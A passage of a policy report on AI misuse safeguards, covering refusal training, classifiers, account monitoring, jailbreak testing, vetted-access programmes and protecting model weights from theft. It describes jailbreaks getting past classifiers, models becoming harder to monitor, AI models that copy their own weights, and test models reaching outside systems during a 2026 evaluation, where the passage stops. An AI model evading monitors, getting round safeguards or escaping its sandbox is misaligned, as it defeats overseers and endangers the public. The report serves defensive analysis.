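AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases its warning on tests the institute ran before models were released. As models become harder to monitor, those tests are affected too, because if a model's written reasoning no longer shows why it failed a task, an evaluator has less evidence that the failure was genuine. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it has seen no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

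## Safeguards that block dangerous use

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model, Fable 5.2, is open to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

Developers can add safeguards when they choose the training data, when they train the model's behaviour, while the model is answering a request, and when they review an account's activity over time. The Code of Practice lets a company choose which of these safeguards to combine, but Measure 5.1 requires them to withstand deliberate attack, including jailbreaks (requests designed to get past the safeguards) and further training that removes them. How much they must withstand depends on how the company releases the model.

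Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires companies to test their safeguards, most thoroughly those on which the case for release depends. A company needs a lot of evidence about its biology filter if it relies on the filter to stop its model from helping with a biological weapon, but little if it considers the model too weak to help anyway. The company must also consider whether anyone has already got around the safeguard and how likely the safeguard is to become less effective.

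### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Before training a model, a developer can use a program to score each document in the collected text and discard those about dangerous subjects, such as making weapons. If this works, the model lacks that knowledge, so neither an attacker who gets past its refusals nor a thief who copies it gets the knowledge from it.

The program will miss some documents, and a capable model may infer some of the removed material from ordinary textbooks. A user can also paste the missing material into a request, or an AI agent can look it up. The developer has to filter before a long training run and cannot easily correct mistakes afterwards.

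Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. Some dangerous biological knowledge appears only in specialised papers, but a model's hacking ability comes largely from its programming skill, which no developer would remove from a product for programmers.

Companies publish little about how they use data filtering to block dangerous use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists removing duplicates and sorting documents with classifiers among its filtering methods, but its account of the training data names no dangerous subject that the company filtered out. The Code's example of filtering concerns bad habits in models, such as writing down reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how much protection data filtering adds.

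### Training the model to refuse

After the main training, the developer trains the model on examples of requests and the responses it should give. The model should tell a student how an infection spreads but refuse to help someone who wants to spread one. This method needs no separate program, and the refusals work wherever the model runs.

It fails when a request differs too much from the examples, or when a dangerous purpose is clear only from the context. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold improvement. It is still too high for refusals to be the only protection. If every new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

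1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Newer models do not always refuse more reliably. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own chat site improved the results. Companies that build products on the model write their own instructions, so they may not get the same benefit.

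A model can also refuse harmless requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI also trained it to refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so two people can get different responses to the same question.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

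A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks a request, the model's answer or both, and labels them allowed or dangerous. OpenAI also uses classifiers that check the model's internal numerical activity, which may reveal a dangerous subject even when the wording hides it. A developer can retrain a classifier in weeks without changing the main model.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when the company's classifiers flag a request, the conversation often continues with a less capable model. With Fable 5, the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests on the 5.1 models, every attack that got past the safeguards ran on the substitute rather than the strongest model. This arrangement protects people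 only while the substitute is fairly harmless, and the substitutes also become more capable with each generation.

A developer can make a classifier miss fewer dangerous requests by letting it block more harmless ones, and Anthropic chooses to do this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway. An attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier then usually gets a response only to a request from this margin.

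A jailbreak that unlocks only one harmful behaviour is of limited use to an attacker. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, and a safety margin offers little protection against it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

This is why developers combine layers. If an attack had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals and a 1% chance of getting past a classifier, and the two failed independently, its chance of getting past both would be

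0.085 × 0.01 = 0.00085,

or about 1 in 1,200. In practice the layers are not independent, because a disguise that makes a request look harmless to the model may also make it look harmless to the classifier. An attacker can also try thousands of times if nobody notices.

### Monitoring accounts

Account monitoring is meant to catch persistent attackers. A monitoring system examines a customer's requests over days or weeks, so it can detect someone who splits an attack into pieces that each look harmless. The company can respond to a suspicious pattern with a warning, tighter limits or a ban. OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users to cover more of their activity.

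Anthropic keeps data from the use of its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says the purpose is to catch new kinds of attack, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false alarms. Keeping the data reduces privacy, and customers with strict confidentiality rules may be unable to accept it.

Monitoring often detects misuse too late to stop the first dangerous answers. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts, although identity checks make that harder.

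### The cost of false alarms

Malicious requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose that a model receives 100 million requests and that 1 in 100,000 is malicious, which makes 1,000 malicious requests. A classifier that catches 99% of them flags 990. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it adds about 100,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is

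990 / (990 + 100,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 in 100. A company that banned customers after a single flag would therefore mostly ban innocent people.

A wider safety margin makes the problem of false alarms worse. If it raises the share of malicious requests caught to 99.9% and the share of harmless requests flagged to 0.5%, the classifier stops nine more malicious requests but raises about 400,000 more false alarms. That may be a good trade if one of the nine could have shut down a hospital, but most of the people whose harmless requests are flagged would not have been victims of the attack.

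False alarms fall mainly on people whose work resembles an attack. If security researchers and biologists send 1% of all requests but receive 90% of the false alarms in the original example, the classifier wrongly flags 9% of their requests and 0.01% of everyone else's. A researcher who sends ten requests then has about a 61% chance of being interrupted at least once (1 − 0.91¹⁰), if the flags are independent.

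Account monitoring does not solve this problem. If the company investigated anyone with three flags in ten requests, ordinary customers would almost never reach that number by chance, but about 5% of the researchers would. To tell a researcher from an attacker, the company needs to know who the customer is.

How much these safeguards hinder legitimate work is hard to measure from outside. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, users complained that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, the model had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's results showed that cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of their effect on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus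 5.

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intends them to cause in the long run. It warned customers that the safeguards could stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

A biologist whom a filter moves to a weaker model could lose a good part of the stronger model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise that Anthropic ran to measure danger, and they give a rough idea of the potential loss. Of 16 people who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the weaker Opus 5.5.

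### How developers test their safeguards

A developer tests safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI repeats every jailbreak from earlier rounds to check that its fixes still work, then uses its latest automated attackers to search for new jailbreaks. Outside specialists also attack the system. Before GPT-5.6, the automated attackers found universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI improved its defences against them.

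The result of a jailbreak test depends on how hard the testers try. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from tests with jailbreaks that OpenAI assembled, and a new method could succeed much more often. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 before its release, but someone may find one later.

AISI's best-known cyber results come from models with their safeguards off, so they don't measure how well safeguards block dangerous use. The US centre CAISI tested the safeguards themselves after an incident in June 2026.

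Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of the method, it issued its export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. According to Anthropic, less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight older or rival models it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safeguards' safety margin.

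The comparison is good evidence that this particular output gave attackers nothing new, and anyone with access to those models can check the comparison. It is weaker evidence about what else a malicious user might have obtained through the bypass.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company gives no figures from those tests, so the public cannot tell how long CAISI tried or what it attempted.

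The incident also showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison is right.

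By September, Anthropic had also changed which requests it blocked. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 had treated as suspicious. A safeguard's success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the developer wanted it to block at the time.

### Comparing refusals across developers

Companies choose their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) tests 18 models from nine developers on the same 1,188 items, which come from 19 public benchmarks and are sorted into the Code's four specified risks.

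Models may have seen the published items during training, so the researchers did not count answers to the original wording. They reworded each item, changed its tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. They also set the request in a fictional workplace, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the task. Two AI models graded most of the answers. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

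The researchers then calculated the results in two ways. One averages the scores for all versions of an item, and the other takes only the lowest. A model that refuses every version but one can have a high average, but its worst-case score for that item is zero. The worst case better reflects the position of an attacker, who needs only one version to work. It lowered the models' scores by between 14 and 37 points and produced these results for the developers, out of 100:

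| Developer | Overall | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 |
| xAI | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 |
| Google | 50.9 | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 |
| Meta | 33.9 | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
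| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 |

Mistral, which signed the Code, scored lowest, while Z.ai, a Chinese company, scored higher than Google. The scores do not measure legal compliance, and the researchers do not claim that they do.

The two grading models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two top-ranked developers, so their grading may be suspected of bias. Human graders checked a sample of about 95 answers and agreed with the models almost as often as the humans agreed with each other. Rewording is a larger problem because it can change what a request means. A person who compared 96 reworded requests with the originals judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but the figure for manipulation was only 67%. Some of the low manipulation scores may therefore come from poorly reworded requests.

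Refusal tests also leave out how much a model could help if it did answer. The researchers let users of their website include this by combining a model's safety score *s* with a measure of its general ability *c*:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*,

where *w* is the weight that the user gives to ability. Take a strong model with *s* = 73 and *c* = 60, and a weak one with *s* = 36 and *c* = 15 (the ability figures are invented). If ability counts for nothing, the strong model looks twice as safe. With *w* = 0.5, the strong model scores √(73 × 40) ≈ 54 and the weak one √(36 × 85) ≈ 55. The order reverses because the weak model has less dangerous help to give. No calculation can determine the right weight, since it depends on what one fears.

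The study includes Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not Fable 5.1 or Astra, whose safeguards matter most. Simple rewording is also much milder than an attack by a skilled person who spends weeks on one model. FAR.AI, a research organisation, separately ranks models by their resistance to such attacks.

### Open-weight models

The score for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, may be the most misleading in the study. Its worst-case score of 65.9 was slightly above that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, but it depends on refusals that anyone who downloads the model can remove. Of the four layers, only data filtering might still offer much protection, and a determined user could train the filtered-out knowledge back in.

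Many legitimate users are also drawn to open-weight models because the developer cannot control them. Security researchers can work without the repeated interruptions they face with closed models, and more people can examine the model for faults. Zhang doubts that the benefits to defenders will outweigh the help to attackers, at least in the short term, partly because defenders cannot yet fully trust AI tools in important systems.

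The further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the longer the safeguards on closed models can delay an attacker. In 2026, AISI estimated that the lag in cyber ability was four to seven months. If that holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. An older estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which Zhang cites, puts the general lag at six months to a year.

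*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, cites a gap of only 3.3% on the Arena Leaderboard. That leaderboard ranks models by which answers people prefer, so a small gap there does not imply a small gap in hacking ability. In CEPS's pessimistic scenario, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos arrives within 18 months, but AISI's figures suggest it would arrive sooner.

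Before publishing the weights, a developer can still filter the training data and test the model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals trained away. The Code requires safeguards to withstand further training and to suit the method of release, so a signatory cannot base its case on refusals that a user can easily remove.

OpenAI tested how well gpt-oss resisted tampering before releasing it in August 2025. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biological work. Zhang also reports that the best models were within five points of the estimated level of human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risk, although other open-weight models performed about as well. Developers often judge a release by this marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available.

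A developer can also offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights later, if at all. The Code lists this as an example of a safeguard. The delay gives the developer time to learn how people misuse the model and defenders time to repair flaws. Zhang notes that government bodies regard restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

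Regulators can do little to restrict a model once its weights are published. CEPS notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but people could still download the weights. It wants the EU to place duties on GitHub and Hugging Face, the websites through which most such files are distributed. If those duties included checking powerful new models before hosting them, they would add a review that does not depend on the developer's cooperation. A developer could still publish the weights elsewhere, and CEPS notes how easily copies spread.

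## Releasing a model to vetted users first

A filter that blocks attackers also blocks people who repair software, since both ask a model for much the same help. A developer can ease this problem by checking who its users are and giving its least restricted models only to those it approves. If this gets a cyber model to defenders before attackers have anything as good, the defenders can also repair the flaws it finds before anyone exploits them.

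### What the head start depends on

Defenders have to finish the repairs before the head start ends. Suppose a model finds a flaw and people need a week to confirm and report it. The software's maintainers then take two weeks to write a patch, the average Anthropic gives for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. Large organisations take another 30 to 60 days to install it. The total is 51 to 81 days if everyone starts their part immediately.

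Attackers must also lack an equally good model during that time. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would be long enough. But on 7 May, 30 days after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws.

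GPT-5.5 did not end the head start over attackers by itself, because OpenAI sold it with safeguards and kept the less restricted version for vetted users. An equally good model that attackers could run without safeguards would have ended it. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, as AISI estimated, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

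Vetted users also have to guard against misuse of their access. A dishonest employee could use the model for an attack, or a criminal could take over an account. Either would be less serious than theft of the weights, because the developer can still close the account.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and named eleven partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

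According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners could use the model to search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. The company offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

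The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April.

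On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

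### Many flaws, few repairs

In *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

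Progress is easier to follow in open-source software, where Anthropic counts the flaws at each stage. By 22 May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects, with these results:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
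| Patched | 75 |

The delay came from the human work of reproducing each flaw, reporting it and designing a repair. False alarms were a smaller problem, since about nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws it had reported. The two-week average probably leaves out the 455 flaws still unpatched, so the estimate of 51 to 81 days is optimistic.

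Anthropic said this was partly because the reports were recent. Developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, so the company expected many more patches soon. It also thought it was unaware of some patches because maintainers do not always announce them.

The first explanation has weakened since then. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic's count for flaws of every severity on 22 May as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 2,096 that maintainers had received but not confirmed as fixed. Known repairs had therefore risen by 105 in about three and a half months, or 30 a month. At that pace, the reports already waiting would take

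2,096 / 30 ≈ 70 months,

or almost six years. Unannounced repairs make the true pace faster, but it would have to be many times faster to finish before freely available models catch up. More than 90% of the findings had not even reached a maintainer.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was at least much better than Anthropic's previous model. Schneier also objected that Anthropic withheld the details behind its figures. Secrecy about unrepaired flaws protects the software's users, so this objection is strongest for flaws that maintainers have already fixed.

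OpenAI reports a higher repair rate from a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which it develops and tests patches before maintainers review them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. The accepted patches equal 24% of the findings, compared with 0.8% in VulnCheck's count for Anthropic. The comparison favours OpenAI because it worked on far fewer projects, but a volunteer maintainer can probably do more with a tested patch than with another bug report.

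Companies that repair their own code are even faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so defenders could do much of this work without a restricted model.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

On 9 June Anthropic began offering the same capability in two forms. The public could use Fable 5, which had filters for cyber and biology requests, while organisations with access to Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5. Days later, a US government directive forced the company to withdraw both for the rest of the month.

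Access widened after the models returned. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's source code and recommends patches for people to approve, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 followed in the autumn, each released alongside a public Fable model with the same version number. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

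Once Claude Opus 5.5 was available, restricting only the Mythos models would have achieved little. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Claude Opus 5.5, which any customer can use with safeguards on, scored 67.6% with them off. An attacker who got past its safeguards would have had a better tool than the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore also vets customers who want looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models.

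### How Anthropic vets its users

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members itself, and other organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply, and began moving Glasswing members into the top tier. The programme has three tiers, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains:

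| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

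Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want one of the two higher tiers must also submit evidence about their security work. Anthropic asks them to "attest" that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and limit outgoing network connections, so it appears to rely partly on their word. The checks therefore establish who an applicant is more reliably than how well it will guard its access.

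Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to work for clients, and the clients may not send requests to the model themselves. No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days, as it does with Fable. Some customers are exempt, which protects their secrets but makes abuse harder to detect. Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring that runs on data in the customer's own storage.

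The company has a separate programme for life scientists, whose work its biology filters would otherwise interrupt.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started in February 2026 with identity checks that individuals could complete themselves. In April it extended the scheme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that a company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promises clear, objective criteria. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) was less impressed, pointing out that users still had to apply again to get OpenAI's best security tools.

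Those tools are versions of OpenAI's general models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for code that exploits a published flaw in a tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 refuses by default. If the user is a verified defender, it writes the code but will not help test it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also helps with the live test.

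In August OpenAI divided the scheme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general model, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models carried out requests for advanced attack techniques:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
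| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model was still trained to refuse them. Blue helps with more routine work that the filters would interrupt. For advanced work, OpenAI had to train a separate model, which will do almost anything on the list for whoever controls an approved account.

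Account security is therefore a large part of the scheme. Individuals submit a government ID through the verification company Persona, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update. According to OpenAI's help pages, existing individual users had until 1 October to add a hardware security key, a small device that ensures a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires separate approval for the company's newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. By default, the API accepts requests to that model only from approved network addresses.

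OpenAI monitors how customers use Daybreak and bans them from reselling access or testing systems without permission. By default, customers cannot opt out of data retention. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups that could not easily pay for it, such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes have become more alike, and both now combine identity checks, tiers of access and monitoring. However, OpenAI trains separate cyber models, while Anthropic loosens the safeguards on its general models. Axios notes that selective access also lets both companies sell a dangerous capability while keeping it from the public.

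### The European objection

In its July 2026 Action Plan, the European Commission accepts that safety may justify limiting access to a model. It objects that developers often do not disclose how they choose which organisations get access, and that these decisions are often made outside Europe. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure may then get a model too late to protect themselves. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that ENISA joined Glasswing only after intense lobbying by Brussels.

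One argument against widening access is that each additional user gives attackers another way in. If every approved organisation had a 0.5% chance a year of letting an attacker use its access, there would be, on average, one breach every four years with 50 organisations, one a year with 200, and 500 a year with 100,000. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such models eventually, and that no developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

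The first users' repairs also protect the most people. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, it protects hospitals in Germany as well as in America, whereas a hospital that repairs its own system protects mainly itself. This is a good reason to start with the makers of widely used software, but not to start only with American ones. Starting only with American companies also does nothing for software that only European authorities or companies maintain.

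Concern about misuse is an even weaker reason to keep access criteria secret, because a developer can publish the main ones without admitting anyone new, as Anthropic did in October. European organisations now at least know what they have to prove. However, Anthropic can still withdraw access at its own discretion, and it reviews every application for the top tier with the US government. A European company that wants to test attacks on a power grid may therefore need approval from an American developer advised by American officials.

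Better access rules would not remove this dependence. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said in the July debate that Europe's main dependency was on the infrastructure behind AI models and that too few European companies were working at the frontier.

### The European Blueprint for structured access

In response, the Commission and ENISA are writing a European Blueprint for structured access to advanced AI capabilities for cybersecurity. It was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. As of early December, the Commission had apparently not published it, so its contents are known only from the Action Plan.

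The Blueprint is to set access criteria for different kinds of organisation, including EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. It will explain how to identify eligible organisations and what security they need so that their access does not create undue risk. Organisations that received a model would share what they learned. Developers would tell European authorities early about planned access programmes, so the Commission could learn of a programme like Glasswing before it becomes public, if the developer cooperates.

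Developers will not have to follow the Blueprint. The Record calls it the Action Plan's most significant measure but notes that the plan has no legal force. Developers may still have a reason to use the Blueprint, because the Code of Practice lists staged access as an example of a safeguard. The Commission intends the Blueprint to identify measures that can help developers manage systemic risk. A company that followed it could cite this in its Model Report, although the AI Office would still have to judge whether the model's risks were acceptable.

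The Blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access, as Washington did in June. The Action Plan names no specific steps for this. Defenders could switch to another company's model, but a government that blocks one American developer can block others. They could also use open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely and which the Commission considers already useful for defence. These models would be some months behind the best closed ones, but they can still find many flaws, and defenders already have more flaws to repair than they can manage.

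The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. A joint purchase could give smaller countries more bargaining power and a contract that sets out when a developer may end the service, but an export ban would override that contract.

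## Preventing theft and escape before release

Vetting a model's users achieves little if someone steals its weights. An unreleased model can also do harm from the tester's computers if it reaches outside systems during a test, as happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in 2026.

### What the Code requires against theft

Companies that have signed the Code of Practice protect their models under its Commitment 6. The commitment covers the weights and the physical sites that hold them, and it lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It still applies after a closed model launches, because customers never receive the weights. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

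The company first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. Samwald and colleagues define the outsiders as a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The group already has major infrastructure for attacks but no access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled staff, spies who have taken jobs at the company, and AI models that copy themselves.

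Many of the protective measures in Appendix 4 concern the places where someone could copy the weights. The company keeps a register of every device and location that stores them, and receives an alert if anyone copies them to a device it does not manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into memory that does not keep them permanently. Because the weights must be readable while the model runs, the Code also calls, where appropriate, for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data during use.

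Only people and programs that need the weights may access them, and the company reviews these permissions at least every six months. It checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could get access. The Code's rules on generous access for outside testers do not override these checks.

The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the systems that use the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in

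10¹² / 10⁸ = 10,000 seconds,

or less than three hours. At 1 megabyte a second, the same theft would take more than eleven days. The limit only buys time, so the company also needs a security team that watches for suspicious activity and responds to it.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, if it justifies the change in its Model Report. It may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. A company that underestimates how capable its next model will be could therefore introduce them too late.

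### Protection against states

The Code's outside attacker has no government behind it. The description closely follows the third of five attacker categories in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that the Code mentions as guidance. RAND set a security level for each category:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
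| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those agencies in their top-priority operations |

The Code's minimum therefore corresponds roughly to level 3. Each developer decides for itself which attackers to expect, but if its model can break into well-defended networks, it should arguably include foreign intelligence services, since such a model is an obvious target for them.

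The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not promise protection against states that specifically target the company. Anthropic has since acknowledged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

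Anthropic does not say which of RAND's levels these measures reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes similar work and also gives no level. Outsiders cannot tell from either account whether the company could keep out a determined state attacker. The AI Office will probably learn more, because a Model Report must state the Security Goal, how the protections meet it and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's.

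### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The Code's measures against insiders include sandboxes, which are closed environments that separate a model from other systems. Sandboxes matter most in tests of hacking ability, because testers tell the model to attack something.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the classifiers that protect its products and with reduced refusals, according to its first account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). A research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the actions that followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

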